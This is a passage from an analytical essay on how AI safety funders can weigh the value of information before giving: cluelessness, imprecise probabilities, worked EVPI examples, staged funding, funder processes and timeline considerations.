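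Having many independent funders makes this worse. Suppose a project's true value is −1 and each funder's estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. Each funder then has a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that the project is worthwhile. If ten funders judge it independently, there is an 82% chance that at least one makes this mistake, and a single funder is enough for the project to go ahead. This is called the unilateralist's curse. The remedy is for funders to share their doubts before anyone pays and to take other funders' refusals seriously.

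### What if nobody can tell which choice is better?

The harms considered so far are specific enough to model, but philosophers also have a more general worry, which they call cluelessness. Most consequences of any action lie in the distant future, where nobody can foresee them, and together they may matter far more than the predictable ones.

*Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016) gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. Helping her shifts the timing of the rest of the day by a few seconds, both for the two people and for everyone they meet. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds almost certainly means a different child. Everything that child does, and all that follows, is then partly a result of helping the old lady.

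Greaves points out that these effects don't cancel out. If an action has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit, the total will typically be about 80 units from zero. That is far more than the value of helping someone across the road, so nobody can be much more than 50% confident that any action will turn out better than the alternative.

Greaves argues that this is harmless for decisions based on expected value. There is no more reason to think that helping the old lady will lead to a tyrant's birth than that not helping her will. The two possibilities get equal probability, so only the foreseeable effects make a difference to expected value. This reasoning uses a principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. The principle can give contradictory answers depending on how one divides the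 possibilities, but Greaves considers it reliable enough here.

Greaves calls this the simple kind of cluelessness. In the complex kind, people have reasons to expect large effects in both directions and don't know how to weigh them. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, discusses Greaves's example of bed nets. Saving children's lives might raise the future population, or lower it if parents respond by having fewer children. A larger population could be good or bad for the long run. Because there is evidence on each side, nobody can simply assume that the effects balance. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that the problem is worse than she believes.

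The monitor grant raises similar questions. A good monitor might prevent a catastrophe, but it might also encourage companies to give AI agents more power, or governments to put off regulation.

### Ranges of probability

Mogensen suggests that, when the evidence is this unclear, a rational person may have no single probability for an outcome. Philosophers represent such a person's beliefs as a set of probability functions, each compatible with the evidence. Mogensen considers a decision rule called maximality, by which the person should prefer one option to another only if its expected value is higher under every function in the set.

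Suppose the funder estimates a 1% to 3% chance that the monitor grant removes ten basis points of risk, and a 0.5% to 2% chance that it adds ten. If every combination of these probabilities is possible, the expected effect ranges from adding 0.1 basis points of risk to removing 0.25. Under maximality, the funder may make the grant or refuse it, but may not conclude that the two choices are equally good.

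Mogensen applies this to the Against Malaria Foundation, which saves a child's life for roughly $4,500, and the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which spends about $7,500 on a treat for a seriously ill child. If the set of probabilities is wide enough to reflect people's ignorance of the long-run effects, someone who wants only to do the most good need not prefer the malaria charity. So cluelessness is no reason to move money from AI safety to bed nets, because the long-run effects of the nets are just as unclear.

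One reply is to insist on a single probability. *Solving the moral cluelessness problem with Bayesian joint probability distributions* proposes calculating the probability of each link for bed nets, such as whether short-run fertility affects long-run fertility, and then maximising expected value as usual. The title of Lewis (2023), *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, suggests a related interpretation, that a person may have a probability that is merely fragile, so new evidence could easily change it.

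In *Should you go with your best guess?*, DiGiovanni (2025) challenges the assumption behind such replies. He suggests that a person may sometimes judge one outcome to be neither more nor less likely than another, nor exactly as likely. Coverage Critic gives the example of an atheist who puts the probability of an all-powerful god at 2% but probably couldn't say why it isn't 4% or 0.5%. The choice between those last two figures could change the result of an expected-value calculation eightfold.

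Others object to maximality itself. Mogensen admits that it can permit an option that no function in the set ranks first. For example, a technical grant might remove ten basis points and a policy grant none on one view of AI, with the amounts reversed on another view. A third grant might remove one basis point on both views. Maximality permits the third grant because neither of the others beats it on both views, even though on each view one of them beats it by nine basis points. An alternative rule permits only options that at least one function ranks first. This would exclude the third grant but still permit the other two.

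Mogensen concludes that no compelling decision theory can give the distant future its full weight, account for the depth of people's uncertainty, and support the usual rankings of charities all at once. A funder could avoid this conflict by giving up one of the three, for instance by judging grants only on their effects within the next few decades. That is a choice about values that more data would not settle.

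Some options can be ranked even when the ranges are wide. Suppose the monitor team could halve the chance of harm by keeping part of its method private, without making the monitor less useful. That version is better under every probability function in the funder's set, so the funder can insist on the change even if it can't tell whether the grant is better than no grant.

### How free advice can look harmful

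Ranges of probability cause a further problem for value-of-information analysis, because Good's theorem, that free information can't hurt in expectation, assumes precise probabilities.

Suppose a grant costs 4 units and yields 10 if the monitor works, which the funder considers exactly 50% likely. Its expected gain is 1 unit. A reviewer offers a free opinion on whether the monitor works, but the funder has no idea how accurate the reviewer is. The reviewer might be right 90% of the time, or might have a hidden interest and be right only 10% of the time.

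If the reviewer says the monitor works, the probability that it does equals the reviewer's accuracy, which is somewhere between 10% and 90%. If the reviewer says it doesn't, the probability that it works is one minus the accuracy, which gives the same range. The funder's estimate therefore widens from a precise 50% to a range of 10% to 90% whatever the reviewer says, an effect philosophers call dilation.

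After either opinion, the grant's expected gain is between −3 and +5 units. A funder who judges options by their worst case would refuse the grant whichever opinion it heard, and so gain nothing instead of the 1 unit it expected before. It would give up as much as 1 unit to avoid hearing the opinion.

The theorem still holds for each possible accuracy taken separately. If the funder knew that the reviewer was right 90% of the time, it would follow the advice and expect to gain 2.5 units. If it knew that the reviewer was right 10% of the time, it would do the opposite and expect the same gain. At 50%, it would ignore the advice and expect to gain 1 unit. The loss therefore comes from using the cautious decision rule without knowing the reviewer's accuracy.

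The funder can avoid the loss by choosing a plan before it hears the opinion. Making the grant whatever the reviewer says has an expected gain of 1 unit for every possible accuracy, while following the advice could lose 1.5. A cautious funder would therefore plan to make the grant regardless. That plan is hard to stick to, because after hearing the opinion the same funder will think the grant too risky. A funder could instead test the reviewer on questions with known answers, as in Cooke's model, which would narrow the range of possible accuracies.

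### Possibilities and options that nobody has listed

Even a set of probability functions covers only the possibilities somebody has thought of. When researchers first proposed reinforcement learning from human feedback, a funder could not have estimated its effects correctly, whatever probabilities they chose, without imagining the mass-market chatbots that the technique later helped make usable.

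An analyst can add a line for "something else", but has little basis for giving it a value. Suppose there is a 10% chance that some overlooked effect will matter, and its average size could be anywhere from five basis points of added risk to five of reduced risk. This contributes between −0.5 and +0.5 basis points to the estimate, so it could outweigh the monitor's expected benefit of 0.2 basis points.

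A project's supporters usually write the first list of its effects, and they have thought harder about its benefits than about its harms. The effects they overlook are therefore probably more often harmful than helpful, so an analyst who enters zero for overlooked effects is likely to overrate the project. A funder could pay someone to look for missing harms and record how often these searches reverse a decision. If reversals were rare, the funder would have some reason to trust its lists, at least for effects that appear within a few years.

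Missing options cause a different error, because EVPI covers only the options in the model. In the earlier example with agendas A and B, EVPI was 4.4 units. If studying B also had a 5% chance of leading to an agenda C worth 100 units, the study would be worth about 8.8 units, twice the supposed upper limit.

The funder can't calculate this beforehand, because it would need to know how likely it is to discover C and how much C is worth. If it knew that much, C would already be on its list. A funder who rejects an exploratory study because it costs more than the EVPI may therefore be making a mistake. Leaving out undiscovered options usually makes the estimate of a study's value too low, because finding a new option can't hurt a funder who evaluates it accurately and is free to ignore it.

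AI agents may not solve this problem by themselves. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, the agents mostly used one familiar approach to each failure, and 98% of their methods for sycophancy were variations on the same idea. When the researchers accepted only methods that an AI judge rated as novel, the results on the original benchmarks were at least as good. In the longer audits, the novel method did much better on power-seeking and worse on sycophancy, which nobody could have known without testing it.

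A funder could estimate the value of exploration by counting how many of its past exploratory grants led to a research agenda that nobody had planned. It would also have to count the grants that led nowhere, which are easier to forget.

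## How much should a funder spend on finding out before it gives?

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026, it expected to commit more than $1 billion that year, and it had committed $352 million in August alone. At this scale, an extra month of investigation might prevent a $50 million mistake, but it would also delay money that could be useful now.

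Other funders are growing too. The estimates for 2026 in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) add up to about $1.85 billion for 13 funders with roughly 140 staff in total. The dollar total includes some double counting because funders also give through one another. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, accounts for $250 million of it and has publicly named three people who work on AI resilience. The foundation gave only $7.6 million across all causes in 2024, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026).

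### How funders decide

Coefficient Giving now typically requires only one person besides the investigating grantmaker to approve a grant. It recently took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Other funders take from days to months.

| Funder | Expected giving in 2026 | Who decides | How long it takes |
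|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | The investigator and usually one other person | 12 days for the grant above; up to three months for open calls |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $64 million | Two donors, advised by twelve part-time recommenders | Five months for the main 2026 round |
| Lightcone Commons | $45 million | Several donors, who can follow any of 15 part-time evaluators | Two months planned for the first round |
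| BlueDot Impact | $11 million | Its own staff | Five days on average for grants up to $20,000 |
| Transformative AI Fund | $4 million | One full-time head with part-time advisers | Six to eight weeks |

Evaluators at Lightcone Commons receive 2% of the money that donors allocate through them, which would be $1 million on a $50 million grant. Lightcone Commons thinks this is worth paying because there are few reliable signs of a good grant, and applicants can fake most of them.

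Coefficient Giving's global health teams require each dollar to produce benefits worth at least 1,000 of the funder's own units, according to a passage that the blogger Zvi (2026) reproduces in *Giving Tuesday*. On that basis, the funder would pay $1.7 million for a 1% chance of repealing an American shipping law ten years early. Its AI grantmakers also talk about a minimum return, but they have no comparable agreed unit for measuring it.

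### Too little rigour, or too much delay?

An AI policy group closed after several AI safety funders turned it down, and its former head argues that these funders decide mostly by intuition. The critic had earlier helped run grant competitions for homelessness services, which scored each application on a written rubric and let everyone see the scores. An application could earn up to eight points, for example, for providing as many apartments as promised. The AI safety funders' rejection letters contained no scores or benchmarks. The critic wants these funders to publish a rubric and explain any decision that departs from it, and estimates that this would cost a funder giving over $100 million a year about $600,000 a year.

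Replying to the critic, one grantmaker worried that groups would chase the points, for instance by booking hundreds of useless meetings with congressional staff. Another had once suggested scoring grants in "micro-dooms", each worth a hundredth of a basis point, but had since decided that estimating correctly was too difficult and that funders mostly have to rely on qualitative judgement. A third said their fund had no common criteria because it deliberately used people with different principles.

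These are good reasons not to follow a points total mechanically, but the critic did not propose that. A funder also couldn't use a rubric to learn which grants reduce risk, because nobody has that evidence. Writing down predictions is an easier improvement. A grantmaker needs only a few minutes to record, for example, a 30% chance that two companies will adopt a monitor by 2028, and the funder can later check how often such predictions came true. Longview Philanthropy, another large funder, says it includes numerical predictions with the grants it recommends.

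Other people complain that funders investigate too slowly. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a Coefficient Giving hiring post from May 2026, says that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and that without that person the money would usually sit in an account for another year. A commenter who sometimes advises SFF found this puzzling, because SFF's temporary recommenders investigate for a month or two and then move millions of dollars. The commenter could name five organisations that could each use another $10 million, and argued that Coefficient Giving could copy SFF's method unless it does harm, in which case SFF should stop using it.

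Coefficient Giving's grantmaker replied that some of these organisations want a wider range of funders, and that others could use more money but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's minimum return. Some were waiting to be investigated, and others had received a grant too recently for staff to review them again. New hires would also spend much of their time identifying gaps and recruiting founders, which takes far longer than judging applications.

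The hiring post's figures imply a rough cost of investigation. If a grantmaker moves $30 million in 250 working days, an extra day on one grant delays $120,000 of other grants. If a year's delay reduces the value of those grants by a fifth, the day costs $24,000. An extra day on a $50,000 grant is worthwhile only if it raises the grant's expected value by almost half, while on a $50 million grant an increase of 0.05% is enough. At this rate, even the three to five hours per grant that Sempere's group exercise took would cost about $9,000 to $15,000.

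Zvi (2025) gives similar advice in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, after three rounds as an SFF recommender. He did not have time to investigate every promising application seriously, and he tells small donors to do only as much checking as is worth the time.

### A $50 million decision

Suppose a funder is considering a $50 million programme to train AI safety researchers. The funder thinks there is a 70% chance that the programme is good and produces 1.3 units of benefit per dollar, and a 30% chance that it is bad and produces 0.5. One unit is the benefit of giving a dollar to the best alternative.

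The programme averages 1.06 units per dollar, so a funder that had to choose now would pick it and expect benefits worth $53 million.

With perfect information, the funder would avoid the programme if it were bad. The programme has a 30% chance of being bad, and avoiding it would then save 0.5 units per dollar, so the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), the most any study could be worth, is 0.3 × 0.5 × $50 million = $7.5 million.

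A real study would make mistakes. Suppose it flags 70% of bad programmes but also wrongly flags 20% of good ones.

| Result | Probability | Chance that the programme is good | Programme's benefit per dollar | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 35% | 40% | 0.82 | Alternative (1.00) |
| Not flagged | 65% | 86% | 1.19 | Programme |

The study changes the decision 35% of the time, and each change gains 0.18 units per dollar, so it is worth 0.35 × 0.18 × $50 million = $3.15 million before subtracting its cost. *A general treatment of the moral value of information* gives the same shortcut for any trial. The trial's value is the number of times people will use the result, multiplied by the chance that it changes their minds and by the gain when it does, minus the cost. If other funders were about to spend $50 million on similar programmes and could read the study, its value might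 double.

The study's value also depends on how confident the funder is at the start. A funder more than 85% sure that the programme was good would fund it even after a flag, so the study would be worthless to them.

### What waiting costs

The calculation so far assumes that the funder loses nothing by waiting for the result. Suppose instead that waiting reduces the benefit by 5%, whichever option the funder then chooses. The expected benefit with the study falls from $56.15 million to $53.34 million, only about $0.34 million more than the funder would get by acting at once. A $500,000 study that was well worth buying without the delay would now cost more than it adds.

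If waiting reduces a grant's benefit by more than 5.6%, even a free study isn't worth waiting for. At the Center for AI Safety's discount rate of 20% a year, that reduction takes about three months. A new comparison of accepted and rejected applicants would take much longer. Looking up what happened to past applicants might take only weeks, but none of the 17 talent programmes in the audit described earlier had published such a comparison.

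The funder could also start the programme and study it at the same time. For example, it could give $10 million now, run the study while the programme spends that money, and then decide where the other $40 million should go.

| Plan | Expected benefit if waiting is free | If waiting costs 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Give $50 million now, without a study | $53.00 million | $53.00 million |
| Study first, then give | $56.15 million | $53.34 million |
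| Give $10 million now and study, then decide on the rest | $55.52 million | $55.52 million |

Studying before funding is better than doing both at once only if waiting loses less than about 1.1% of the benefit. If the benefit shrinks by 20% a year, that allows a delay of 18 days. Coefficient Giving's 12-day decision would lose 0.7% at the same rate, so shortening an investigation like that one would gain little.

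Funding in stages requires a programme that can stop early without losing what it has already achieved. If stopping wasted all of the first $10 million, the funder would carry on even after a flag, because the whole programme would then be worth $41 million on average, compared with $40 million from moving the remaining money to the alternative. The study would not change the funder's decision, so the funder should either commit to the whole programme or not start it.

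A funder should also study first when a grant might do harm that ending the grant wouldn't reverse, for example by leading to the publication of a method that speeds up dangerous AI. In that case even the first $10 million could be a mistake.

Several funders already give in stages. Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind, a call for people to found new AI safety organisations, offers $200,000 to $2 million at first, up to $20 million at the next stage, and $20 million to $200 million or more after that. Manifund reports that about 40 people can make quick grants for SFF from budgets of $400,000 to $500,000 each. More than 95% of the applications SFF evaluated in its past main rounds had already received a quick grant.

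### Is it better to fund what nobody has tested?

Funders usually prefer projects with more evidence behind them. In the 2017 talk *The Moral Value of Information*, Askell argues that when two projects have the same expected value, altruists should often prefer the one with less evidence.

If one coin has never been tested and another has landed heads about half the time in a million flips, a person should give each a 50% chance of landing heads next time. But five heads in a row would change the estimate for the first coin and barely change the estimate for the second. Askell calls the second estimate more resilient. Testing is worth more when an estimate is less resilient, because the result is more likely to change a decision.

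Askell then imagines a doctor choosing between drugs that cost $100 per patient. Two well-tested drugs each add five years of life on average. A new drug adds either two years or ten, with equal probability, so it averages six. A $5,000 trial would reveal which. The doctor would then prescribe the new drug if it adds ten years and an old one if it doesn't, for an average of 7.5 years per patient, 1.5 more than without the trial.

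On these numbers, the trial is worth its cost for any budget above $25,000, which is enough to treat 250 patients. Askell put the threshold much higher, at 2,000 patients. With $25,000, the doctor could give 250 patients the new drug and add 1,500 years of life. Paying for the trial first would leave enough to treat 200 patients, who would gain the same 1,500 years.

Askell's argument was partly a reply to Karnofsky's warning, discussed earlier, about acting on wild guesses. The two positions are compatible if the funder shrinks its estimates first, because the argument then applies only to projects whose estimates are still about equal. In the abstract of a later chapter, *Evidence neutrality and the moral value of information*, Askell (2019) accepts that someone with a sceptical prior may need strong evidence before expecting any project to do much better than nothing.

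Some AI safety projects stay untested even after a funder has paid for them, so an untested project doesn't necessarily have a high information value. A funder can learn within a year whether a monitor catches planted sabotage, but may never learn whether a piece of theory made a catastrophe less likely. Askell's argument therefore supports funding new projects whose early steps somebody can observe, especially if the funder will make hundreds of similar decisions.

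### Does work for short timelines have more leverage?

How much a funder loses by waiting depends on when transformative AI arrives, and so does the kind of work worth funding. Coefficient Giving has a team that plans for the possibility that it arrives within the next few years, while its other AI teams spread their work across different possible arrival dates.

One argument for concentrating on scenarios where AI arrives early is that each extra person counts for more when few others have worked on the problem. Cotton-Barratt's model includes this effect. But if AI arrives later, researchers will have had more time to build up knowledge and organisations, and society may handle the change better.

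Two researchers tried to quantify part of this by estimating how good the future would be if humanity avoided an AI takeover and AI fully automated AI research in 2027, 2035 or 2045. One put the value at 0.21, 0.27 and 0.14 of the best possible future, and the other at 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. Their absolute values differed by a factor of three to five, but both valued the 2035 case more highly than the 2027 case, the first by 29% and the second by 54%.

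By their estimates, someone who could reduce takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case would have to reduce it by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case to have more leverage there. The funder also has to consider how likely each case is. If 2035 is twice as likely as 2027, work aimed at 2027 has to reduce the risk by about 2.6 to 3.1 points to match work aimed at 2035. These figures rest on many guesses, as one of the two acknowledged, but they show why "short timelines have more leverage" isn't enough to decide where the money should go.

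The researchers thought that well-informed people who can start direct work today probably meet the condition and should concentrate on short timelines. They were less convinced that funders meet it, because large sums are hard to spend well when new organisations have little time to grow. They advised funders to focus on dates closer to 2035.

Funders still need not wait until then to give. Coefficient Giving points out that organisations need time to hire and make plans, so money received today is worth more to them than money received in two years. A grant made now can build an organisation that does its most important work in 2035.

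There are also arguments for keeping some money back. *AI safety philanthropic capital*, a model from July 2026, projects that donors will want to give $6.84 billion a year but the field won't be able to absorb all of it until 2033. Delaying a grant does little harm if the money would have gone to a weak project. In Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor discuss saving money to pay for AI labour once AI progress becomes extremely fast.

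Saving is risky, however, if the savings are in AI shares. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One commenter on the draft reported an estimate of 10% from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but would have guessed higher. A 10% chance of losing 80% is an expected loss of 8%, although the shares might also rise. Another comment was that money for AI safety may be worth much less if AI has slowed down.

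### Choosing without the full calculation

Funders often use simpler rules because they lack the numbers for a value-of-information analysis. Many compare problems by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. Importance is the good that solving the whole problem would do. Tractability is the share of the problem that 1% more resources would solve, and neglectedness is the percentage by which an extra dollar increases those resources. Multiplying the three gives the good done per extra dollar.

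Suppose solving one problem would remove 100 basis points of risk and the field spends $100 million on it, while solving another would remove 50 basis points and the field spends $10 million on it. If 1% more resources would solve 0.1% of either problem, an extra $1 million would remove 0.1 basis points if spent on the first and 0.5 if spent on the second. The second problem is the better choice, even though it is smaller, because the field spends so much less on it.

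This rule assumes that progress rises smoothly with money. If the second problem needs a $100 million laboratory before anyone can make progress, the extra $1 million achieves nothing. The rule also works better for choosing a field than for choosing a team within it, since every team working on a problem gets the same three scores.

A funder can also divide its budget between worldviews, meaning broad sets of beliefs about what matters and how the world works. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes budget decisions of this kind and says the organisation has no single theory of how to make AI go well. Suppose a funder gives 60% credence to a view on which technical research produces 10 units of value per dollar and policy work produces 2, and 40% to a view on which technical research produces 1 and policy work produces 12. Technical research has the higher average,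 at 6.4 units compared with 6.0, so a funder maximising expected value would spend the whole budget on it.

Splitting the budget 60/40 lowers the average only slightly, to 6.24 units. If the second view is right, though, the funder gets 5.4 units per dollar instead of 1. Accepting the lower average makes sense for a funder who doesn't fully trust its credences or who wants to avoid a very bad result. The split also depends on how the funder counts worldviews, because if each got an equal share, anyone could increase a favourite view's share by dividing it into two.

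Spreading money can raise the average too, if returns fall quickly. In *The Flood*, Leicht argues that only a handful of advocacy groups in Washington are ready to receive the coming wave of AI safety money, and recommends a broader portfolio because sending too much through so few would provoke a backlash.

Funders can also accept many failures in the hope of a few very large successes. In 2019 Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 to a students' side project that later became MATS. The first cohort had five fellows and the programme had no permanent full-time staff, but cohorts have since grown to around 100. A funder who had demanded strong evidence would probably have refused the grant.

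This approach assumes that the best projects produce enough benefit to cover the cost of all the others. If one $250,000 grant in 100 produces benefits worth $50 million and the rest produce nothing, the benefits are worth twice what the funder spent. If only one in 400 does, they are worth half. A funder can't learn which of these is closer to the truth by looking back at MATS.

It also assumes that a failed grant loses only the money. *Our grantmaking process*, from the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, rejects that comparison with venture capital, because a bad grant can speed up dangerous AI or make an unsafe company look responsible. One commenter on Coefficient Giving's hiring post said that the organization's early grant to OpenAI looks "fairly terrible" in hindsight. A funder looking for large successes can therefore skip much of the research into whether a project will work, but it still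 has to investigate whether the project could do serious damage.
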